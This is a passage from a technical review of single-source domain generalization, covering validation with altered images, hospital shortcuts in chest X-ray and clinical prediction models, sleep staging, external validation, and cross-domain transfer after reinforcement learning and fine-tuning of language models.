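With only one source domain, researchers have no second domain to hold out, so they usually choose settings using held-out data from the source, which has the same spurious correlations as the training data. In the digit example, this would select the classifier that relies on colour, whether or not colour predicts the label in other domains. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) describes the same problem in real training runs, where versions of a model with high validation accuracy often did badly on the test domain.

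*Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum, 2024) proposes validating models on artificially shifted data. The method uses 76 image alterations from a standard software library, arranged in ten groups. The validation set contains ten copies of each held-out source image, each changed by a random alteration from a different group. The method selects the model with the highest accuracy on these copies.

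The study covered over 4,500 trained models across seven combinations of dataset and network. Choosing both the method and the learning rate on the altered images gave test accuracy 15.4% higher, in relative terms, than choosing them on unaltered images, and over 98% of the accuracy possible when choosing on the test data. The benefit was much smaller when tuning a single setting, at 1.0 percentage point for the learning rate and 2.3 points for the weight on a loss term that encourages the use of shape.

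The largest gains came from choosing between methods. Across the published methods and the paper's own, accuracy on unaltered source images had a weak negative correlation with test accuracy, and by that measure most of the methods seemed no better than ERM. Choosing a method by its accuracy on the altered images raised test accuracy by 22.2 points on PACS and 7.3 points on a smaller version of DomainNet.

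An artificial validation set is not a fair test if training uses the same alterations. Efthymiadis and colleagues found that an artificial validation set overestimated the performance of one published method, probably for this reason. They therefore train with half of the groups of alterations and validate with the other half, then swap the halves and average the two scores. After choosing the settings, they train the final model with all the alterations.

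This is the most practical remedy for someone with only one source domain, but like augmentation in training, it relies on assumptions about what will change. Most of the tests used datasets where shape is a good guide to the class. The good results therefore show that the library's alterations suit those shifts, and a user with a different kind of target would have to judge whether the alterations suit it too.

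*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines how information about the target domain gets into published results. One way is by choosing settings using data from the test domain. In experiments with several training domains, this raised average accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points compared with choosing them using source data. The advantage shrank by 24% to 53% when one trained model had to serve two test domains, and by 35% to 79% when it had to serve three, since it is harder to find settings that happen to suit several targets.

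Single-source experiments can follow this advice without extra work, because a model trained on photographs can be tested on paintings, cartoons and sketches with the same settings. Doing so makes published comparisons fairer, but it does not help anyone choose a model without target data. A gain of about a point matters more when comparing SAM and Adam on average, where it is as large as SAM's lead, than on each benchmark, where the differences between them are much larger.

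Performance also depends on pretraining. Yu, Zhang and colleagues compared training a whole ResNet-50 with training only its last layer, which leaves the features learned from ImageNet unchanged. On OfficeHome, training only the last layer gave better results (67.9% against 65.5%), so training on the source domains had added little to those features. On PACS, the two methods did about equally well on photographs (97.7% and 97.4%), but training the whole network was far better on sketches (77.1% against 45.9%), which look least like ImageNet.

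They recommend starting from random weights or from *self-supervised* pretraining, which uses images without their labels. With one such method, training the whole network on OfficeHome gave 57.3% accuracy and training only the last layer gave 43.4%, so the training domains again affected accuracy. Self-supervised pretraining removes the ImageNet labels from the comparison, but the network may still have seen many photographs. It also lowers accuracy by about 8 points when the whole network is trained, which is acceptable for comparing algorithms but not for building a classifier that people will use.

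## Clinical models trained at one site or in one trial

Hospitals differ in their patients, their equipment and the way they label diseases, so a diagnostic model trained at one hospital and used at another can face several kinds of shift at once. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran an early large test of this with 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

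They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table gives each network's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
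|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

Each single-hospital network did significantly worse at the other hospital than on new patients from its own. Both also scored lower in Indiana, but not significantly so. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the NIH network there runs from 0.644 to 0.807, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

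Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia using pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. Its AUROC was 0.931 on the pooled test set but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. The pooled score is higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. If we pair each pneumonia image in the pooled test set with each image without pneumonia, about 73% of the pairs combine a pneumonia image from Mount Sinai with a pneumonia-free one from NIH. A rule that simply ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of those pairs right. Zech and colleagues found that this rule alone has an AUROC of 0.861.

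### How the hospital becomes a spurious feature

A network can exploit a difference in disease rates between hospitals only if it can identify where an image came from. A network trained to do this named the correct hospital for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have been enough to hide the source, because in a sample of NIH images, any one of about 36 of the 49 regions in each image was enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

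Bayes' rule shows why training rewards the use of this information. For lung findings x at hospital h,

$$\frac{P(\text{pneumonia} \mid x, h)}{P(\text{none} \mid x, h)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{pneumonia}, h)}{P(x \mid \text{none}, h)} \times \frac{P(\text{pneumonia} \mid h)}{P(\text{none} \mid h)}$$

The last factor is 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH. If the findings are equally informative at both hospitals, the best prediction for the same-looking lungs has odds about 43 times higher at Mount Sinai. This is correct for a model used only at these two hospitals and at these disease rates. At a third hospital, an image that resembles Mount Sinai's in contrast or compression gets a higher score for reasons unrelated to the patient.

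To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five datasets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. All five had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
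| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the rates moved apart, the score rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. The confidence intervals for Indiana are nearly 0.2 wide and overlap, so the fall there is weak evidence on its own. The widening gap between the last two columns is much stronger evidence that the networks were using the hospital as a predictor.

In the original data, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUROC in Indiana (0.815), so these results don't show that pooling makes a model worse elsewhere. However, its pooled test score of 0.931 greatly overstated its performance in Indiana.

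Training at one hospital doesn't remove the problem either, because its data can contain several domains. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. A correlation between scanner and disease could disappear when the hospital replaces its machines.

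### Adding a second hospital

Extra training data can hurt a model even when the data come from a hospital where the model will be used. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, used four public collections of chest X-rays and nine yes/no labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. They trained a network on one hospital's data, with and without data from a second hospital, and tested both versions on both hospitals. This gave 108 combinations of first hospital, second hospital and label.

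The measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among four groups of test images (those with and without the disease at each hospital). Adding training images from the second hospital lowered it in 47 of the 108 cases (43%). When the total number of training images was held fixed, the share rose to 51%, so part of the usual benefit of a second hospital comes from having more images.

Suppose the disease is more common at hospital A than at hospital B. A network could take a shortcut by predicting disease for every patient from A and no disease for every patient from B. This would correctly classify diseased patients at A and healthy patients at B, but misclassify the rest. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, adding data raised accuracy on the patients the shortcut classifies correctly and lowered it on the rest, as we would expect if the network had started to use the shortcut.

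The hospital was as easy to recognise here as in the earlier study. A network could identify which of four hospitals an image came from 73% of the time using only the central 8 by 8 pixels. A linear classifier could also identify the hospital almost perfectly from the internal features of networks trained only to detect disease, even for hospitals absent from training.

The network's ability to recognise the hospital may not explain all of the harm. For most diseases, the harm was greater when the added hospital had a lower disease rate. Adding mostly healthy images can also make a network less likely to classify images from any hospital as diseased, which would lower accuracy on the diseased groups. Worst-group accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the cut-off between "diseased" and "healthy", so moving the cut-off might recover some of the loss.

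Compton and colleagues balanced the data by discarding healthy images from the hospital with less disease until both hospitals had the same disease rate. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had done harm, but the balanced data from both hospitals beat the first hospital's data alone in only 33 of those. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital had not done harm, probably because it discards data. Extra data nearly always helped with enlarged hearts but seldom with pneumonia, perhaps because pneumonia is harder to see, which makes the hospital a relatively more useful clue.

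### Predicting who will respond to antipsychotic drugs

A model trained on a clinical trial might transfer better than one trained at a single hospital, because a trial can recruit at dozens of hospitals. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) tested this with five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, which recruited at 194 sites on four continents. Two trials enrolled adults with chronic illness, and the other three enrolled adults in a first episode, older adults and teenagers. The researchers trained models to predict which of 1,513 patients would be in remission after four weeks, using 217 variables such as age, symptom scores, blood tests and treatment.

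The model was an elastic net, a regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful predictors towards zero. The researchers measured its *balanced accuracy*, on which guessing scores 0.5. This is the average of sensitivity (the share of remitting patients the model identifies) and specificity (the share of non-remitting patients it identifies).

| Tested on | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Significantly above chance |
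|---|---|---|---|
| The training patients themselves | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients in the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Another trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| The fifth trial, after training on four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The fall from 0.72 to 0.60 is ordinary overfitting. Only the further fall to 0.54 comes from changing trials, and even that may be exaggerated, because the researchers chose the model's settings using the same held-out patients that produced the 0.60. More surprisingly, training on four pooled trials did no better on average than training on one.

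Chekroud and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The patients may differ too much between trials, the trials may not have recorded the information that matters, or outcomes may depend on details such as recruitment and treatment procedures. Those details are the same for everyone in a trial, so a model trained on one trial cannot learn their effects.

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, propose the simpler explanation that 217 predictors were too many for the number of patients. They pooled 18 trials, including Chekroud and colleagues' five, and drew training and test patients at random from the pool, so the two sets did not differ systematically. With 33 predictors, an elastic net had an average balanced accuracy of 0.58. Adding 184 columns of meaningless simulated data lowered it to 0.54, the same average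 that Chekroud and colleagues had found across trials.

They also trained a combination of five models on 17 trials at a time and tested it on the remaining one. For 16 of the 18 trials, the result was within the range expected from random splits of the patients. Models trained on the largest samples reached 0.68 on three further trials not used in training.

*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) also reports successful transfer. The data came from 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 in a first episode of psychosis. Models trained on one group predicted remission in the other with a balanced accuracy of 63.5% to 65.7%, compared with 62.4% to 69% within their own group.

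These results make it likely that some predictive signal carries over between trials, and that the first study's long list of predictors helped to hide it. Hieronymus and colleagues acknowledge that differences between trials may still have contributed. They also describe their prediction accuracy as far from clinically useful, and it may partly reflect the trivial fact that patients who start with milder symptoms are already closer to the cut-off for remission.

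### Heart failure at two Boston hospitals

Some clinical models transfer well. Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, used 1,400 notes from Massachusetts General Hospital and 1,400 from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The best model was a logistic regression on counts of words, diagnosis codes and prescribed drugs. When trained at Massachusetts General and tested at Beth Israel, it had an AUROC of 0.927. When trained at Beth Israel and tested at Massachusetts General, it had an AUROC of 0.968, the same as when it was trained and tested on both hospitals together.

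The task helps to explain the high scores. The label recorded whether the doctor writing the note had affirmed a diagnosis of heart failure, so the model only had to find a diagnosis that was already written down. In the model fitted to both hospitals, "CHF" and "congestive heart failure" had the largest positive weights, while phrases such as "CHF father" and "no CHF" had negative weights. These words mean the same thing at both hospitals, which makes them close to ideal invariant features.

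As for the difference between directions, Sumsion and colleagues suggest that the hospitals may classify heart failure or record medical histories differently. Their cohort counts offer a more specific possibility. The table shows the share of notes in which annotators found heart failure, according to whether the patient's record contained a diagnosis code for it. (Two column headings in the original appear to be misprints, so these figures follow the group sizes given elsewhere in the paper.)

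| Diagnosis code in the record? | Massachusetts General | Beth Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 48% | 39% |
| No | 13% | 30% |

The code was a strong clue at Massachusetts General but a weak one at Beth Israel. A model trained at Massachusetts General would therefore tend to give the code too much weight at Beth Israel, while a model trained at Beth Israel would have to rely on the words. Comparing the two models' weights, or repeating the test with the notes alone, could check this explanation.

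How the researchers selected notes may also have mattered. The Beth Israel sample had no notes from patients with a code but none of the listed drugs, and its 1,400 notes came from only 428 patients, compared with 1,398 patients at Massachusetts General. The Massachusetts General notes might also be easier to classify. The paper gives no score for a model trained and tested within a single hospital, so readers can't tell whether one hospital's notes were better for training or the other's were easier to classify.

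### Sleep staging from one dataset

Heart-failure notes contain words with stable meanings, and sleep recordings contain stable features that researchers can try to build into the model. Sleep staging assigns each 30 seconds of a night's recording to wakefulness, rapid-eye-movement sleep or one of three other stages. Human scorers follow standard rules based largely on brain rhythms, such as slow waves in deep sleep. These rhythms are much the same across datasets, even though equipment, electrode positions and patients vary.

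*SleepBand* (Lu, Hu and Chen, 2026) restricts the first layer of its network to Gabor filters, each of which responds to a narrow band of frequencies. The network can move the bands but cannot learn arbitrary patterns in the raw signal. During training, it must also give consistent predictions when the strengths of some frequencies change slightly.

Researchers trained models on each of five public datasets in turn and tested them on the other four. MixStyle and FACT are general-purpose methods that create variety by mixing the statistics or frequency content of training examples.

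| Training dataset | ERM | MixStyle | FACT | SleepBand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleepEDF | 61.8% | 52.6% | 54.0% | 66.8% |
| HMC | 69.6% | 67.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| ISRUC | 70.0% | 69.6% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| SHHS1 | 70.0% | 71.1% | 69.2% | 72.1% |
| CinC 2018 | 66.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 73.8% |
| Average | 67.6% | 65.0% | 64.4% | 72.3% |

SleepBand beat ordinary training from every source, by 2.1 to 7.0 points. The two general-purpose methods did worse than ordinary training on average, perhaps because they disturb the frequencies that define sleep stages. On held-out data from the source, the methods scored almost the same, with ordinary training at 83.1%, MixStyle at 83.5% and SleepBand at 84.0%.

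Even SleepBand loses about 12 points on a new dataset. Ordinary training on four datasets averaged 74.7% on the fifth, better than SleepBand trained on one, although four datasets also contain more recordings. SleepBand trained on four datasets reached 77.2%. Using knowledge of sleep physiology partly made up for the lack of variety in a single dataset, and it still helped when the training data were more varied.

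The type of filter also mattered. Replacing the Gabor filters with another kind of frequency filter lowered single-source accuracy from 71.7% to 65.3%, below ordinary training, but lowered four-source accuracy by only a percentage point. A sensible idea about which features are stable is therefore not enough if the design details are wrong.

### What one external test can show

Testing a model on data from a different institution or population is called *external validation*. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) found only six eligible studies of CT and MRI models that reported both internal and external results, with a median drop in AUROC of about 0.03. They also cite an earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms, in which 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10.

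A small average drop in performance across models can hide large drops in individual models. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) tabulates external tests, including a brain-imaging model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at a new hospital and a voice model whose AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78. A handwriting model's balanced accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages left out of training. In *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (2026), a review of eye cancer studies, all three externally tested models performed about as well or better on external data, with AUROCs changing from 0.864 to 0.931, 0.885 to 0.880 and 0.849 to 0.861.

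The choice of external dataset can determine whether a model appears to transfer. Kutlu and Çolak (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, trained eleven models to detect abnormal heart sounds in recordings from children. The deep networks had AUROCs of about 0.82 to 0.90 on new patients from the same dataset. No model exceeded 0.738 on an external dataset of mostly adult recordings made with varied equipment, but the best model reached 0.985 on a second external dataset, which had uniform recordings of four heart-valve conditions and normal hearts.

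A large enough test at one hospital gives a good estimate of how a model performs there. If the model fails, that disproves the claim that it works everywhere, but a success is much weaker evidence about other hospitals. Ruling out occasional failures, or measuring how much performance varies, requires testing at many randomly chosen hospitals. A single test also cannot show whether a low score is due to a bad model or a difficult set of patients.

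AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so a model with a high AUROC can still make poor decisions. The best heart-sound model had an AUROC of 0.985 on the uniform dataset but missed 28% of the abnormal recordings at the standard cut-off. One kind of error can also increase while the other barely changes. Suleman and colleagues describe a model for neck fractures whose sensitivity was similar in a group of older patients (86%, compared with 85%), but whose specificity fell from 94% to 70%, raising the rate of false alarms among patients without a fracture from 6% to 30%.

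A model can even pass an external test by using a feature that makes it useless in practice. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tube could score well at every hospital whose X-rays include treated patients, but miss a collapsed lung in someone who has just arrived in the emergency department. Finding that error requires a test on untreated patients, and adding more hospitals with the same mix of X-rays would not reveal it.

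## Language models post-trained on one domain

In research on language models, "one domain" usually means one domain of post-training, the stage that adjusts a model for particular uses. Before that stage, pretraining teaches the model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of web pages, books and code, so it has already learned from almost every kind of text before it is trained on mathematics or programming problems. If a model post-trained on mathematics is then tested on law, the result shows whether the extra training strengthened, preserved or damaged what the model already knew, not whether law can be learned from mathematics.

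Most of the studies below use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which suits problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, and each answer usually earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In mathematics the program compares the final result with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. For science questions with free-form answers, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, use a small language model as the judge. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each reward R_i with the rewards of the other answers to the same problem:

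$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an A_i of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. The model never sees a worked solution, so it can only build on reasoning it already sometimes produces.

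### Eighteen models inside and outside their training domains

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. The models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and for most of them the reinforcement learning used mathematics, code or both. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive" questions about medicine, law, finance and facts in tables. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points on benchmarks from a model's training domains and fell by 3.19 points on the rest.

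The changes varied widely between models, from −26.0 to +30.1 points inside the training domains and from −27.9 to +24.3 outside them. Twelve of the 18 models got worse outside their training domains and six got better. The changes outside have a standard deviation of 13 points, so if the models were a random sample, the average loss of 3.19 points would have a standard error of about 3.1. The evidence that models generally get worse outside their training domains is therefore weak, although 13 of the 18 gained more (or lost less) inside those domains than outside.

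The effect of post-training on one domain can be unpredictable, as the Absolute Zero Reasoner models show. Their developers used the same method to train models of three sizes on code.

| Parameters | Change on code | Change on other domains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | −6.3 | +2.6 |
| 7 billion | +30.1 | −23.3 |
| 14 billion | +25.0 | +24.3 |

Hu and colleagues cite the 7-billion-parameter model as evidence that reinforcement learning itself causes poor transfer, because it used almost no outside training data. But the 14-billion-parameter model improved by nearly the same amount everywhere.

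Some of the largest changes may have little to do with reasoning. A finance model's accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions answered yes, no or maybe, fell from 3.26% to 1.28%. Random guessing would get about a third right, so the scoring program probably failed to recognise most of the model's answers both before and after training.

The 18 models also differ in their training data, algorithms and starting points. Hu and colleagues therefore trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model three times, each time on 40,000 problems from a single domain (mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive reasoning). The mathematics model improved on mathematics and code but got worse on knowledge-intensive questions. The code model improved on code and got worse outside it. The model trained on knowledge-intensive reasoning improved on mathematics, stayed about the same on code, and got worse in its own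 domain. They suggest that loosely structured reasoning includes the skills needed for structured problems. A simpler possibility is that "knowledge-intensive reasoning" isn't one domain, since practice on questions in one subject may not help with legal documents or financial tables.

They repeated the mathematics run with another algorithm, DAPO, and another starting model.

| Starting model and algorithm | Change on mathematics | Change on other domains |
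|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GRPO | +3.13 | −1.81 |
| The same model, DAPO | +3.96 | −1.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO | +6.47 | +1.41 |

All six changes are statistically significant. The gap between the two columns is about 5 points in every run, which supports the claim that training on one domain helps that domain most. Whether the other domains gain or lose depends on the starting model.

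### Where the cross-domain studies disagree

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, code and logic puzzles, separately and together. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in points.

| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.0 | −3.2 | +13.4 |
| Code | −3.3 | +6.5 | +13.5 |
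| Puzzles | +7.0 | +3.9 | +52.9 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | +27.2 | −22.6 | +40.7 |
| Mathematics and code | +24.7 | +7.6 | +16.3 |
| Puzzles and code | +9.6 | +7.4 | +46.1 |

Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained the same model and its 32-billion-parameter version on 3,000 problems from each of six domains. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved after training on other domains. Scores in logic, simulation (predicting what a program will output) and questions about tables improved substantially only when training included problems of the same kind. The researchers suggest that pretraining data contains a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning brings out existing skill in them. They think the other three domains require the model to learn something new.

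The three studies agree that models usually improve most in the domain they train on. They disagree about several of the other effects:

| Training and test domains | Hu and colleagues | Li, Pan and colleagues | Cheng, Hao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics to code | Better | Slightly worse | Better, mainly on easy tasks |
| Code to mathematics | Less consistent | Slightly worse | Better, mainly on easy tasks |
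| Mathematics to logic puzzles | Not tested | Better | Little change |
| Mathematics to knowledge or science | Worse | Not tested | Better |

Much of the disagreement could come from the choice of benchmarks. When Li, Pan and colleagues trained a model on the DeepScaleR collection of mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 82.0% on the programming test HumanEval but fell from 64.8% to 39.2% on MBPP, another programming test. Studies that each used only one of these tests would have reached opposite conclusions. The choice of mathematics problems also matters. Training on CountDown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, reduced HumanEval accuracy to 23.8%.

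The difficulty of the training problems has a similar effect. Cheng, Hao and colleagues compared training on all their mathematics problems with training on a harder selection. The harder selection raised accuracy on a competition test, AIME 2024, from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered it on HumanEval from 82.3% to 73.1%. On MultiHiertt, a difficult test about tables, accuracy rose from 32.0% to 35.5%.

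Training may also improve scores by teaching the model how to present an answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 0.27% of the Zebra logic puzzles in Li, Pan and colleagues' tests. After training on code it solved 31.2%, but Alibaba's instruction-tuned version solved 31.5% with no further training. On the other puzzle test, code training reduced accuracy from 17.9% to 13.9%. The apparent transfer from code to puzzles therefore comes entirely from one test, and probably reflects the model learning to follow instructions.

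Changing the wording around a question can have an even larger effect. Li, Pan and colleagues trained the instruction-following version on puzzles, using a template with instructions to reason first and then mark the answer. When tested with this template, the model solved 73.2% of the problems in MATH500, a standard mathematics benchmark. It solved 1.8% of the same problems with the template normally used for Qwen models, so the drop can't be due to missing mathematical knowledge.

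Mixing domains helped on average but sometimes lowered accuracy in one domain. Training on mathematics and puzzles together lowered code accuracy by 22.6 points, although mathematics alone lowered it by only 3.2 and puzzles alone raised it by 3.9. Training on all three domains gave the best overall average (56.6%, against 50.9% for the best pair), but puzzle accuracy was lower than after training on puzzles and code. In Cheng, Hao and colleagues' study, a mixture of all six domains matched or beat training on the target domain alone. The mixture had 18,000 problems, including the 3,000 from the target domain, so the result shows that the other domains did little harm, but not whether any gains came from the variety of the data or the amount.

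### Imitation and reinforcement learning on the same problems

The other main form of post-training is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared it with reinforcement learning, using only mathematics problems for both. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base to imitate solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B. Another copy wrote its own solutions and received rewards for correct answers. The table shows average accuracy over four benchmarks in each group.

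| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Imitation | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

Imitation improved mathematics nearly as much as reinforcement learning did, but halved accuracy on non-reasoning tasks, which include answering questions in a conversation and following instructions about format. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern among more than 20 existing models. The paper prints an average of 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it averages have a mean of 51.0%.

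The proposed explanation for the accuracy gap between reinforcement learning and imitation is how much each method changes the model. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, and it changed the model's predicted word probabilities much less than imitation did. The evidence from internal activations is less convincing. On non-reasoning tasks, the average shift measured 36.9 after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after imitation, a tiny difference compared with the 32-point gap in accuracy.

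Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain within it. After reinforcement learning, this index is +29.3 for non-reasoning tasks. But relative gains exaggerate improvements from a low starting point, and about 88% of the index comes from a single conversational test, CoQA, where accuracy rose from 10.0% to 28.2%.

A small model can learn a damaging shortcut from imitation when every training example has the same answer. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B to disprove mathematical statements, using only false ones. After imitation training, the share of true theorems that it recognised as true fell from 27% to 0%. Reinforcement learning on more false statements then raised the share to 65% when the reward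 was only for complete success, and to 34% when it also gave partial credit. Accuracy on new false statements was 50% with either reward, so a test within the training domain would not have distinguished them. D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification.

### The same mathematics data and two different models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems to train Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Both models had the same training procedure of 200 GRPO steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 answers to each problem. The table gives accuracy before and after training for some of the 18 benchmarks.

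| Benchmark | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5% to 87.4% | 80.9% to 82.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3% to 33.1% | 25.9% to 28.4% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0% to 23.6% | 24.4% to 21.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.4% to 47.3% | 38.1% to 35.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% to 66.1% | 69.3% to 65.0% |
| MC-TACO (timing of everyday events) | 50.0% to 63.5% | 76.5% to 68.1% |
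| ToolUse (requests to other software) | 30.9% to 22.7% | 43.3% to 52.6% |
| CoQA (conversation) | 11.8% to 53.6% | 52.3% to 78.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% to 59.6% | 69.3% to 68.1% |

The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. Some of these differences are small, but those on ToolUse and MC-TACO are large. A third run, which added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training, raised the model's CodeContests score to 30.2% but lowered its ToolUse score further, to 20.6%.

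The two models differ in prior training as well as model family. Qwen3-14B-Base had only been pretrained, whereas Gemma-3-12B-IT could already follow instructions and improved much less on mathematics. Qwen therefore had more to gain from learning how to present its answers, which may explain part of its improvement elsewhere. This would not explain why Qwen got worse on ToolUse. In one example, Qwen made the single correct request for facts about axolotls before training. After training, it made the same request but then generated made-up conversation and repeated the request, so the scoring program marked the response as wrong.

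These results also conflict with those of Huan and colleagues, who used the same starting model and data source. They found small gains on IFEval (69.2% to 70.0%) and on HaluEval, a test of spotting false statements (35.7% to 40.7%), whereas Cheng, Huang and colleagues found losses of about 7 points on both. Scores can differ even before training. On ACPBench, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 10.7% in Huan and colleagues' study and 54.3% in Cheng, Huang and colleagues', so most of the 55-point gain that Huan and colleagues report on that test may come from the way they ran it. Their trained model also scored higher on mathematics, reaching 55.7% on AIME 2024 compared with 33.1% in the other study.

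Imitation hurt performance more consistently. After training on solutions by Qwen3-32B, Gemma got worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, and Qwen got worse on ten of them. Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggest that the solutions suited Qwen better because they came from a model in the same family.

### Reweighting the model's strategies

Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning. They used another language model to sort 16 solutions per question by strategy. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. For one programming question, eight of the original solutions searched a sorted list, six compared every pair of numbers and two used a third method. After training, all 16 searched a sorted list.

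About 13% of the solutions generated after training used a strategy that was absent from the 16 solutions generated before training for the same question. Training did not necessarily create these strategies, because a strategy with a 5% chance of being used in each attempt has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

Their theory treats solving a problem as two steps, choosing a strategy z and then carrying it out. Training on problem x_i makes strategies that work there more likely, and the effect spreads to a target problem x′ according to how similarly the model represents the two. Write c(x′, x_i) for this overlap, π₀ for the model's original strategy probabilities and π_t for its probabilities at time t in training. Then

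$$\pi_t(z \mid x') \propto \pi_0(z \mid x') \prod_i \left[\frac{\pi_t(z \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z \mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x', x_i)}$$

Suppose the model starts by using strategies a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on both a training problem and a target problem, and only a and b work on the training problem. Partway through training, the probabilities on the training problem might be 0.6, 0.36 and 0.04. If the overlap is 1, the probabilities on the target are the same. If it is 0.5, they are about 0.57, 0.34 and 0.09, so they move in the same direction but more slowly. If it is 0, they stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

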